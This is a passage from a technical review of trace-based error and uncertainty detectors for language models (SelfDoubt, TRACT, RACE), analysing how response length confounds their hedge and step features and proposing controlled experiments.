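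Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier on the markers, which reached an F1 of 0.75 for one model and 0.86 for the other. These figures are hard to interpret without the models' accuracy. If F1 measures how well the classifier identifies correct responses, labelling every response as correct would give the same scores at model accuracies of 60% and 76%. The paper reports no length-only baseline for the classifier.

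Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measured hedging as the share of sentences that contain a hedge, which was about twice as high on Humanity's Last Exam as on Omni-MATH. If hedges were equally common per word on both benchmarks, the models' sentences on Humanity's Last Exam, the harder one, would have to be about 2.1 times as long to explain the difference. That seems unlikely, so the models probably did hedge more on it. However, the list of hedges includes "should", "would" and "mainly", which often express no doubt.

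### Word densities in classroom explanations

Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, measured densities per 100 words in much shorter texts. They had GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro label what teachers said in mathematics lessons using six "talk moves", such as restating a student's answer or pressing for reasoning, and briefly explain each label. The researchers compared the labels with those of trained educators and analysed 30,300 explanations.

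| Words per 100 | Correct label | Incorrect label | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal ("because", "therefore") | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| Contrast ("but", "however", "except") | 1.63 | 1.74 | 0.212 |

Tentative words such as "might" and "could" were more frequent in explanations of incorrect labels (p < 0.001). According to the abstract, incorrect reasoning was five times more likely to rely on them.

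For most talk moves, explanations of incorrect labels were also longer, so the contrast result shows why counts need to be divided by length. If those explanations were 30% longer, they would contain 39% more contrast words on average. Most of that difference would come from length, but a raw count would make contrast words look like a sign of error.

The densities describe large groups and are of little use for judging a single explanation. For the talk move in which students respond to each other's ideas, correct explanations had a median length of only about 22 words. At that length, a density of 0.18 means that about one explanation in 25 contains a causal word, and 0.12 means about one in 38. Checking for a causal word would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.51.

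Some markers also come from the lesson. The paper's example of an incorrect explanation describes a teacher clarifying that "the measurement might not be the whole volume". Ahtisham and colleagues read "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but the word is part of the idea the model was paraphrasing. Causal words may also be more common in explanations of some talk moves than others, and the comparison pools all six moves. The researchers caution that a different prompt or a limit on length could change how uncertainty appears in the explanations.

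### How SelfDoubt builds its marker lists

SelfDoubt, the score by Pandey and colleagues, divides hedges by phrases that announce a check. It builds separate lists of both for each model, in two stages:

1. **Seed words.** Four language models each list 50 words that express uncertainty and 50 that describe testing an answer, five times over. The method keeps words that appear in at least three of the five runs for at least three of the four models. It then uses an embedding model, which represents meanings as lists of numbers, to remove outliers and select the ten most typical words of each kind. The hedges include "possibly" and "maybe", and the checking words include "recheck" and "verifying".
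2. **Phrases from traces.** From 90 traces by the model in question, with no correctness labels, the method collects every phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine of them. It compares each phrase $g$ with the average embeddings of the two seed lists:

$$\Delta(g) = \cos(g, c_{\text{verify}}) - \cos(g, c_{\text{hedge}})$$

Here $\cos$ measures similarity of meaning. A phrase goes on the checking list if its $\Delta(g)$ is high enough and on the hedge list if its $\Delta(g)$ is low enough. The researchers chose both cut-offs separately for each model by inspecting the phrases.

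Response length affects the hedge lists before any scoring begins. A phrase that occurs once per 2,000 words appears in about 5% of 100-word traces and 39% of 1,000-word traces, so it would usually miss the nine-trace minimum for a concise model and easily reach it for a wordy one. Wordy models can therefore get longer lists, and a longer list matches more hedges in the same text.

### The ratio and the fused score

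For a trace with $h$ hedges and $v$ checking phrases, the hedge-to-verify ratio is

$$\text{HVR} = \frac{h}{v+1}$$

Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero. The rationale for the ratio is that hedges are worse without checks, since a check may resolve a doubt. The ratio grows much more slowly with length than a count does, but the added 1 keeps it from being constant. The table assumes two hedges per unit of text, where a unit can be any fixed number of words.

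| Units of text | Hedges | Ratio with one check per unit | Ratio with one check per ten units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.82 | 10.00 |

With one check per unit, the ratio approaches 2 and is nearly independent of length in long traces. With few checks, the denominator stays close to 1 and the ratio behaves like a raw count. (The table divides average counts. If both kinds of phrase occur independently at random, the average ratio after $n$ units is $\frac{a}{b}(1-e^{-bn})$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of hedges and checks per unit. For one check per unit, this gives 1.26, 1.73 and 2.00.)

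A trace with 20 hedges and 19 checks has the same ratio as one with a single hedge and no checks. But a model that checks its work 19 times may well be having difficulty, in which case dividing by checks removes a sign of doubt. Pandey and colleagues report no results for the hedge count alone or for hedges per word, so it's unclear how much dividing by checks helps.

The full score adds the confidence $V$ that the model states when prompted:

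$$s = \frac{-\text{HVR}-\mu_{\text{HVR}}}{\sigma_{\text{HVR}}} + \frac{V-\mu_V}{\sigma_V}$$

where $\mu_{\text{HVR}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{HVR}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the negated ratio, and $\mu_V$ and $\sigma_V$ are those of stated confidence. A higher $s$ means that the answer is more likely to be right. For example, suppose a model's ratio averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its stated confidence averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A trace with six hedges, three checks and a stated confidence of 0.95 has a ratio of 1.5. It is one standard deviation worse than average on the ratio and one better on confidence, so $s$ is 0.

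### Results against trace length

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and BBH (Big-Bench Hard, a mixture of 27 reasoning tasks), for a total of 21 runs. Each run had between 180 and 300 usable questions.

| Score | Mean AUROC over 21 runs |
|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.696 |
| Semantic entropy (ten samples) | 0.741 |
| Stated confidence | 0.745 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.751 |
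| Trace length plus stated confidence | 0.775 |
| SelfDoubt (ratio plus stated confidence) | 0.790 |

Stated confidence, which ranked fourth in this group, improves with either addition. SelfDoubt did better than the combination of stated confidence and trace length, which Devic and colleagues proposed, in 12 runs and worse in 9, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

Trace length alone beat the ratio in six runs:

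| Run | Ratio | Trace length | SelfDoubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.645 | 0.827 | 0.640 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.686 | 0.772 | 0.787 |
| GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-20b | 0.721 | 0.767 | 0.736 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3 14B | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| MMLU-Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.774 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.791 | 0.809 | 0.831 |

It also beat the full SelfDoubt score in two of these runs and tied it in one. Most of the gaps are small for runs of this size, but the gap for Gemini on BBH is not. Averaged over the seven models, length was slightly better than the ratio on GPQA-Diamond (0.751 against 0.738) and clearly worse on the other two benchmarks. BBH mixes tasks such as sorting words and judging arguments, so length there may depend more on the type of task than on whether the answer is right.

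The best evidence for the ratio comes from the runs where length predicted errors worst. In five runs, length had an AUROC below 0.63, while the ratio averaged 0.73. For Qwen3 14B on BBH, length was close to chance at 0.524 and the ratio reached 0.746. If the chance of error steadily rose or steadily fell with length, a score that only measured length could not outperform length this way. The ratio might still identify which BBH tasks are hard for a model rather than which attempts went wrong.

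### Accepting traces without hedges

SelfDoubt first accepts any trace that contains no hedge. Over all 21 runs, 1,384 of 5,455 traces (25.4%) had no hedge, and 1,330 of those (96.1%) led to a correct answer. Accuracy was about 80% over all questions, so it was about 75% for traces with hedges. Claude and Grok produced 60% of the hedge-free traces, so the 96.1% accuracy mostly reflects those two models.

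The rule tests only whether a trace contains a hedge. At one hedge per 200 words, the earlier formula gives a 61% chance that a 100-word trace passes and a 0.7% chance that a 1,000-word trace does, so the rule partly selects for short traces. Dividing by the number of checks doesn't change this, because a hedge count of zero stays zero.

This effect could make the rule look accurate even if hedges contained no information. Suppose half the traces have 100 words and 95% of them are correct, while the other half have 1,000 words and 65% are correct, for an overall accuracy of 80%. If both groups hedge once per 200 words on average, the rule accepts 31% of all traces, and 94.7% of those are correct. This is close to the actual result, although length has an AUROC of 0.73 in this example, higher than in 12 of the 21 runs. The rule's tendency to accept short traces may therefore explain much of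 its success in some runs and little in others.

Indirect evidence also suggests that the rule overlaps with length. After the rule removed the hedge-free traces, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.745 to 0.718. The AUROC of length and confidence combined fell more than twice as much, from 0.775 to 0.715, as would be expected if the rule had removed mostly short, correct traces. The ratio fell to 0.698, the lowest of the scores tested apart from random ranking, so much of its performance came from separating traces with hedges from traces without any.

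Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' rule, which rejects any trace containing one of five words, has the same weakness on Omni-MATH, where longer traces were more often wrong. They found that adding length to a classifier based on 25 harmful words made its predictions worse. But longer traces contain more of those words, so the classifier could already capture some of the effect of length.

Pandey and colleagues also examined the 54 hedge-free traces that the benchmarks marked wrong. They attributed 30 to grading problems, such as incorrect answer keys or formatting, and 16 to ambiguous questions. The other 8 were clear errors. Counting only these as errors raises the estimated accuracy of hedge-free traces from 96.1% to 99.4%, while including the ambiguous cases gives 98.3%. One person made these judgements and did not check the answers marked correct, some of which may be wrong. The audit also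 did not cover traces with hedges, whose accuracy would probably rise too if audited. The 8 clear errors had an average stated confidence of 0.978, so a confidence threshold would have caught few of them.

### Thought summaries and suppressed hedges

For Claude, Grok and Gemini, the researchers had only summaries of the traces, written by the provider's system. The ratio worked less well on summaries than on full traces (0.729 against 0.767), while trace length worked better (0.726 against 0.674). Four of the six runs in which length beat the ratio used summaries. SelfDoubt beat the combination of length and stated confidence in 9 of 12 runs with full traces and in 3 of 9 with summaries. The two groups contain different models, so the summaries may not be the only cause of these differences.

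Shortening a trace can change whether it passes the zero-hedge rule, even when the reasoning and the answer stay the same. A 1,000-word trace with one hedge per 200 words almost never passes. If the provider shortens it to 100 words with the same hedge rate, it passes 61% of the time.

The marker lists matter more for summaries, too. On Claude's MMLU-Pro summaries, using only the seed words lowered the ratio's AUROC from 0.834 to 0.700. Only 7 of Gemini's 775 summaries had no hedges, and only 4 of those 7 led to correct answers. Pandey and colleagues attribute Gemini's poor results to sparse summaries that yielded few candidate phrases. Gemini also had the loosest hedge cut-off of the seven models, which may have contributed by letting phrases that express little doubt onto the list. Tightening or loosening both cut-offs for all models shifted the ratio's AUROC over a range of 12.6 percentage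 points, compared with 2.5 for SelfDoubt.

Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what happens when a model or prompt suppresses hedges. An experiment in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) suggests this could be a serious problem. The researchers lowered the probability of 50 markers, including "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe", in a small Qwen model with its weights stored at reduced precision. The traces became 12% to 23% shorter, and accuracy stayed the same or improved, so fewer hedges did not require a more capable model. If suppression removed every hedge, the rule would accept all traces, and the accuracy of accepted answers would equal the model's overall accuracy.

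### A test of SelfDoubt at equal length

Pandey and colleagues don't control for length in any of the SelfDoubt paper's fifteen appendices. They vary the number of traces, the embedding model, the seed words and the cut-offs, and they test whether the marker lists transfer to another dataset. The abstract of the ICML 2026 conference version doesn't mention a length control either.

The simplest test would be to accept the same number of traces for each model and benchmark, but choose the shortest ones. If these were also about 96% accurate, an operator could count words instead of using the marker lists. A stricter test would compare traces with and without hedges that come from the same run and have similar lengths. The 21 runs contain about 1,060 errors, or about 50 per run, so ten length bins would leave only about five errors in each. Three broad bins per run, or a regression like Wang's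 with a term for each run, would use the data better.

Researchers could control for question difficulty by sampling each question repeatedly and comparing attempts of similar length at the same question. If hedge-free attempts were still correct more often, the rule would be detecting something about the attempt itself. The full traces and the provider's summaries would need separate analyses, because a summary's length partly depends on how much the provider removed.

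## Gating trace features by words per step

Dividing the number of hedges by the number of words or checking phrases works best if a hedge means the same thing in terse and wordy traces. Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that some trace features change meaning with writing style, so their scorer, TRACT, has a verbosity gate that reduces the weight of those features when the traces have a certain number of words per step.

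### The eleven features

Zollicoffer and colleagues sampled ten traces per question at a low temperature (0.3), with a limit of 2,048 tokens each. On most benchmarks, they prompted the model to show its reasoning at each step and put its answer on a last line starting with "Final Answer:". TRACT splits each trace into steps, mostly at blank lines, removes the steps that state the answer, and computes eleven features in three blocks. In the table, a plus sign means a higher value makes the answer look more likely to be wrong.

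| Block | Feature | Calculation | Sign | Effect of longer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Question rate | question marks per step | + | rises with words per step |
| Coherence | Words per step | words divided by steps | + | is itself a measure of verbosity |
| Coherence | Plateau share | share of steps no longer than the step before | + | little |
| Structure | Hedge slope | trend in hedges per step from start to end | + | grows with words per step |
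| Structure | Colon share | share of steps with a colon | − | rises with words per step |
| Structure | Longest step | words in the longest step | − | rises with the number of steps and their length |
| Structure | Maximum step count | steps in the longest of the ten traces | + | rises with the number of steps |
| Structure | Variance slope | trend in the variance of three successive step lengths | + | grows with the square of words per step |
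| Content | Middle difference | 1 minus the Jaccard index of two traces' middle steps | + | depends on the lengths of both steps |
| Content | Final difference | the same for their last steps | + | depends on the lengths of both steps |
| Content | Entity repetition | share of steps that share an entity with the step before | + | rises with words per step |

TRACT divides several totals by the number of steps, but never by the number of words. Longer steps therefore change most of the features even if the style stays the same. For example, if a name appears at random once per 50 words, two neighbouring 20-word steps both contain it 11% of the time, while two neighbouring 40-word steps both contain it 30% of the time.

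TRACT counts any capitalised word as an entity, except function words at the start of a sentence and words that belong to the answer format, so the label of a triangle in a geometry problem would count. One of the four test benchmarks consists of puzzles about people who swap objects, where even a correct solution has to repeat the same names from step to step.

The maximum step count is the feature most directly tied to response length. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe it as a sign that one trace is an outlier and the samples disagree about how much reasoning the problem needs. But it measures only the step count of the longest trace, so ten traces of 30 steps get the same value as nine traces of 8 steps and one of 30. The longest step has the opposite sign and also grows with the number of steps, so the two features partly offset each other, which makes the net effect of length on the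 structure block hard to predict.

Only the hedge slope uses TRACT's hedge list, which mixes words of doubt with contrast markers such as "however". The paper describes this feature as increasing hedge density, but the formula counts hedges per step. If a model keeps hedging once per 100 words while its steps grow from 20 words to 60, hedges per step rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and TRACT would count this as growing doubt.

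To put the features on a common scale, TRACT subtracts each one's median, divides by its interquartile range and cuts off values beyond ±3. Within each block, all features have weights of the same size. The final score is

$$\text{TRACT} = S_{\text{structure}} + (1-\alpha)\,(S_{\text{coherence}} + S_{\text{content}})$$

where $\alpha$ is set by the gate. TRACT gives one score per question, so it can flag a question as risky but cannot show which of the ten answers is wrong.

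### The shape of the gate

If $\bar w$ is the average number of words per step over the ten traces, then

$$\alpha = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\bar w-28)^2}{100}\right)$$

Zollicoffer and colleagues reason that the coherence and content features are most reliable when a response consists of clearly separated steps. Self-directed questions may indicate confusion in terse reasoning but careful exposition in a long explanatory paragraph. The researchers consider the structure features meaningful in both styles, so the gate doesn't affect them.

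Some evidence from coding agents fits the idea that markers are less informative in wordy text. *Strained Coherence* (2026) used a count of discourse markers and a detector that looks for conflict in the agent's reasoning, each of which flagged 16 runs. Both flagged ten of the same runs, all of which failed. The six runs that only the count flagged had a median of 43.5 markers, and four failed. The six that only the detector flagged had a median of 4.5 markers, and five failed. One agent succeeded after writing 46 markers. However, the two groups of six differ by only one failure, and the result would equally support dividing the count by length instead of gating it.

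The next table shows the results of applying the gate to invented traces that all contain one question mark per 100 words, assuming the question rate has a median of 0.20 per step and an interquartile range of 0.20.

| Words per step | 14 | 28 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question marks per step | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Scaled feature | −0.30 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Gate multiplier, $1-\alpha$ | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
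| Scaled feature after the gate | −0.26 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 2.00 |
| Question marks per 100 words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gate removes the feature at 28 words per step and restores it fully at 60, where verbosity has inflated it most. Its multiplier is below one half only between about 20 and 36 words per step. This doesn't match the reason for having a gate. If question marks are unreliable at 28 words per step, they should be at least as unreliable at 60. A gate that closes at some point and stays closed would fit that reason better.

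The difference matters little if the traces rarely exceed 40 words per step. But Zollicoffer and colleagues don't report the distribution of words per step or how they chose 28 and the width of the band. If they chose these values by looking at the test results, the reported AUROCs would be somewhat too high.

The gate also depends on layout. The 400-word train answer from the first section has a multiplier of 0.99 when split into eight paragraphs (50 words per step), nearly zero in fourteen (about 29 words per step), and 0.47 in twenty (20 words per step). Changing only the paragraph breaks can therefore switch two of the three blocks on or off.

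Averaging over ten traces can have a similar effect. If five traces have 14 words per step and five have 42, the average is 28 and the gate closes completely, even though no trace is close to 28.

When the gate closes, the two blocks contribute zero, as they would if every feature were at its median. A question that looked safe on these features therefore moves up the ranking, and one that looked risky moves down. If a model's traces all have close to 28 words per step, TRACT ranks that model's questions almost entirely by the structure block.

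The multiplier from TRACT's verbosity gate does not depend on total length, so ten steps of 28 words get the same multiplier as fifty steps of 28 words. The gate never reduces the weight of the maximum step count or the hedge slope, because both belong to the structure block. It therefore does not correct the hedge slope, TRACT's only hedge feature, for verbosity.

### FORCE and REMOVE

Zollicoffer and colleagues also introduced two tests of whether a detector responds to the reasoning or only to the final answer. FORCE replaces the final answer in every response with the correct one, in a standard format. REMOVE deletes the steps that state an answer. Both keep the rest of the trace and the original label. For example, if the model miscounts the train's minutes and ends with 135, FORCE changes the last line to 145, but the response is still labeled incorrect. Neither edit fixes the calculation,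 so a detector that responds to the reasoning should still work.

Some detectors fail FORCE automatically because it makes all ten final answers identical. Exact-match repetition, which measures how often those answers agree, had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, as did a normalised version of semantic entropy. This confirms that these scores depend on the answers, as their designers intended.

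The results for RACE are more surprising, because it is meant to assess reasoning. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduced RACE, which shortens each trace to its essential steps and adds up four quantities: how far the sampled traces contradict the main one, how much the answers vary, how poorly the main trace predicts the sampled answers, and what share of the entities in the full trace are missing from the shortened one. With Gemma-3-27B on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, RACE had an AUROC of 0.243 under FORCE and 0.590 under REMOVE. With Nemotron-30B on the object-swapping puzzles, the figures were 0.276 and 0.762.

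RACE's last quantity can also depend on length. If a trace mentions 10 entities and the shortened version keeps 5, the missing share is 0.5. If a longer trace mentions 20 entities and the shortened version keeps the same 5, the share rises to 0.75. FORCE and REMOVE cannot detect this dependence because they don't change the entities in the reasoning.

TRACT is stable under the two tests mostly because it removes the answer announcement before computing anything. Its AUROC was the same under FORCE and REMOVE in 12 of the 20 combinations. A count of the words in the reasoning would be just as stable. Zollicoffer and colleagues list response length in their introduction among the surface cues that detectors might exploit, but both tests leave the length of the reasoning unchanged. They describe the tests as necessary checks that cannot prove a detector verifies the reasoning.

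A third experiment has the same limitation. The researchers revealed each GPQA trace one step at a time and recorded how much every detector's score changed. The scores for exact-match repetition and RACE changed most when the final answer appeared, while TRACT's score changed more evenly over the trace. A measure of length would also change evenly, because each new step makes the trace longer.

### Results on four benchmarks

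The benchmarks were BBH-Tracking (the object-swapping puzzles), GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and CausalT5K, which involves judging whether causal claims in misleading stories are valid. This table gives TRACT's AUROC on unmodified traces, under FORCE and under REMOVE, in that order, or a single number if all three are the same.

| Model | BBH-Tracking | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | CausalT5K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
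| Gemma-3-27B | 0.770 | 0.754 / 0.739 / 0.739 | 0.830 / 0.797 / 0.796 | 0.630 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.536 | 0.808 / 0.719 / 0.729 | 0.813 / 0.694 / 0.697 | 0.703 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.604 | 0.629 / 0.637 / 0.637 | 0.754 / 0.675 / 0.756 | 0.600 |
| Nemotron-30B | 0.841 | 0.776 / 0.743 / 0.790 | 0.764 / 0.671 / 0.627 | 0.754 |
| Nova Pro | 0.446 | 0.568 / 0.568 / 0.568 | 0.784 / 0.749 / 0.813 | 0.565 |

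TRACT had the highest AUROC of the eight methods in 17 of the 20 combinations under FORCE and in 14 under REMOVE. Some of its leads are tiny, such as 0.003 over the next method for Nova Pro on GPQA Diamond under FORCE. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 198 questions, the standard error of an AUROC is at least about 0.03.

TRACT's performance varied widely between models. It did worse than chance for Nova Pro on BBH-Tracking and barely better than chance for GPT-OSS-120B. Its average over the four benchmarks was 0.591 for Nova Pro and 0.784 for Nemotron-30B.

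On MATH-500, TRACT was also less stable than its design would suggest. For Nemotron-30B, its AUROC fell from 0.764 on unmodified traces to 0.627 under REMOVE, and for GPT-OSS-120B it fell from 0.813 to 0.694 under FORCE. If TRACT excluded every step that states the answer, these edits should have had almost no effect. The scores fell perhaps because the edits changed or deleted steps that TRACT's own filter had missed.

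Combining TRACT with exact-match repetition in a regression trained on correctness labels gave a higher AUROC than TRACT alone for 19 of the 20 model-dataset pairs. For Nova Pro on MATH-500, AUROC rose from 0.784 to 0.928. This fits Althoubi's finding that agreement between samples had the largest weight in his combined score. An operator who has already generated ten samples should therefore also compare their final answers.

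### Testing the blocks separately

The researchers also ran the scorer with every combination of blocks. Averaged over the five models, the content block alone reached 0.803 on MATH-500, compared with 0.789 for full TRACT on unmodified traces. The structure block alone reached 0.663 on CausalT5K, compared with 0.650 for full TRACT. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Using all three blocks helped on GPQA Diamond, where full TRACT reached 0.707 and the content block alone reached 0.675.

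The structure block's result on CausalT5K is some evidence against a pure length effect. The benchmark's prompt lists five steps for the model to follow, which probably makes the number of steps vary less, so the maximum step count tracks length less closely. But when the number of steps hardly varies, words per step and total length are almost the same measure, so the three other structure features that depend directly on words per step can still reflect length.

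None of these experiments tests the gate. Removing a block shows whether its features are useful, but not whether they become less useful near 28 words per step. Testing that would require comparing TRACT with the gate to TRACT with $\alpha$ fixed at zero, which the paper doesn't do.

### A length-only baseline for TRACT

The paper also lacks a length-only baseline, although the ten traces are enough to compute one. Results from other studies suggest that this baseline could be strong. For Gemma-3-27B on MATH-500, Althoubi measured an AUROC of 0.929 for output length, compared with TRACT's 0.830. For GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA Diamond, Pandey and colleagues measured 0.761 for trace length, compared with TRACT's 0.808. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different prompts and sampling settings, and because TRACT scores a question while the others score a single response.

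The token limits also differed, which could matter for reasoning models. The four reasoning models in Althoubi's tests averaged between 4,376 and 6,105 tokens on MATH-500. TRACT's limit of 2,048 would cut off many such traces before they reached an answer, which would inflate the AUROC of any feature that rises with length. Zollicoffer and colleagues don't report how many traces reached the limit. The problem is probably small for Gemma-3-27B, which averaged 771 tokens in Althoubi's tests.

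Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, ran the kind of length check that TRACT lacks on a score based on token probabilities. The score is the model's lowest average confidence over any sliding window of 2,048 tokens in the trace. Mallappa sampled 16 traces from a small DeepSeek-R1 model for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems, and compared only traces that answered the same problem. To remove the effect of length, she subtracted each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of length, fitted one slope across all problems, and kept the part of the score that the fit didn't explain.

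| | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone (shorter is better) | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest windowed confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone did at least as well as the confidence score, and removing length brought the score to chance. Slow drift in confidence explains much of this, because a longer trace has more time to drift to a low value. When Mallappa extended the same trace from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens on MATH-500, its lowest average confidence fell by 0.74, but by only 0.15 after she shuffled the trace's tokens. TRACT's longest step is also an extreme value and could depend on length in a similar way if step lengths drift.

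### When each correction is appropriate

Gating, normalising and detrending address different problems. Normalising is appropriate if longer text simply gives a feature more opportunities to occur. Detrending, which subtracts the average value fitted for each length, also works when the relation between the feature and length is curved or includes a constant, provided that the fit captures this. Both methods work only if a feature value that is unusually high for the trace's length means the same thing in short and long traces.

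Gating is appropriate if the relation between a feature and errors itself changes with wordiness. For example, a question mark might predict errors in terse traces and predict nothing in prose. No division or subtraction can fix this, because the problem is what the feature means rather than how large it is. But a gate doesn't remove the effect of length from a feature that remains informative. When it is open, as at 60 words per step, all of the inflation gets through. (The first step of Pandey and colleagues' system is also a kind of gate, but it accepts or passes on whole traces instead of changing the weights of features.)

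Some evidence suggests that markers of doubt keep their meaning. Mallappa measured how confidence changed around words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". In both correct and incorrect traces, confidence dropped sharply at the word and recovered over about 50 tokens. On GSM8K, the words appeared 7.7 times per thousand tokens in incorrect traces and 6.9 times in correct ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.3 for the difference. A rate would capture this difference. However, Mallappa did not compare terse and wordy traces, so the markers may still change meaning between them, which is the problem the gate is meant to handle.

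Words per step may also be too crude a guide to style, because the gate cannot distinguish a step with 28 words of restatement from one with 28 words of checking. Wang and Reid compared short and long traces that followed the same plan, and had a language model label what the extra tokens did without seeing which trace was correct. Extra elaboration and restatement did not distinguish the pairs in which the longer trace was correct from those in which the shorter one was. Extra checking did distinguish them for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and, to some extent, for other reasoning models.

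### An experiment to separate the corrections

Zollicoffer and colleagues' existing traces would be enough for a first test. Let $z$ be the sum of the coherence and content features before the gate, leaving out words per step, and let $L$ be the average total length of the ten traces. Researchers could then fit

$$\log\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{correct})} = a + b\,z + c\,\log L + d\,\bar w + e\,\alpha z$$

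with a separate intercept for each model and benchmark. The effect of $z$ in this regression is $b + e\alpha$. TRACT multiplies the features by $1-\alpha$, so if the gate is right, $b$ is positive and $e$ is close to $-b$. If the features mean the same thing at any number of words per step, $e$ is zero and there is no reason for a gate. If $b$ itself is close to zero, the features add nothing to length and verbosity.

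The same regression can test the gate's shape. Replacing $\alpha$ with a curve that rises to 1 around 28 words per step and stays there makes the gate one-sided. If the one-sided gate fits better, the features don't recover their meaning in very wordy prose. Computing $z$ from rates per word or from detrended features shows whether either correction makes the gate unnecessary.

Results within groups of similar length would be easier to interpret than coefficients, but the groups have to be narrow. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, the average AUROC of token count was still 0.54 to 0.57 within fifths of the length range, while it was 0.524 with the ten bins that Braun and colleagues used. Splitting 198 questions into four groups by words per step would leave about 50 in each, and each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.07. Researchers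 would have to pool the five models or collect more data.

This regression compares different questions, so difficulty could still affect both wordiness and errors. A second test could use same-plan pairs like those of Wang and Reid. Researchers would select pairs in which one trace has about 28 words per step and the other has about 14 or 60, then compute the features separately for each trace. The two content features that compare traces would need a group of samples at each level of wordiness. If the gate is right, the features should distinguish correct from incorrect traces at 14 and 60 words per step but not at 28.

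As a final check, researchers could move the paragraph breaks in existing traces without changing any words, then recompute the scores. This requires no new samples or labels. The reasoning is unchanged, so the ranking of the questions should be too. Hedges per 100 words and a hedge count detrended on total words would both pass this check exactly. TRACT would not, because both its features and its gate depend on where the steps begin and end.
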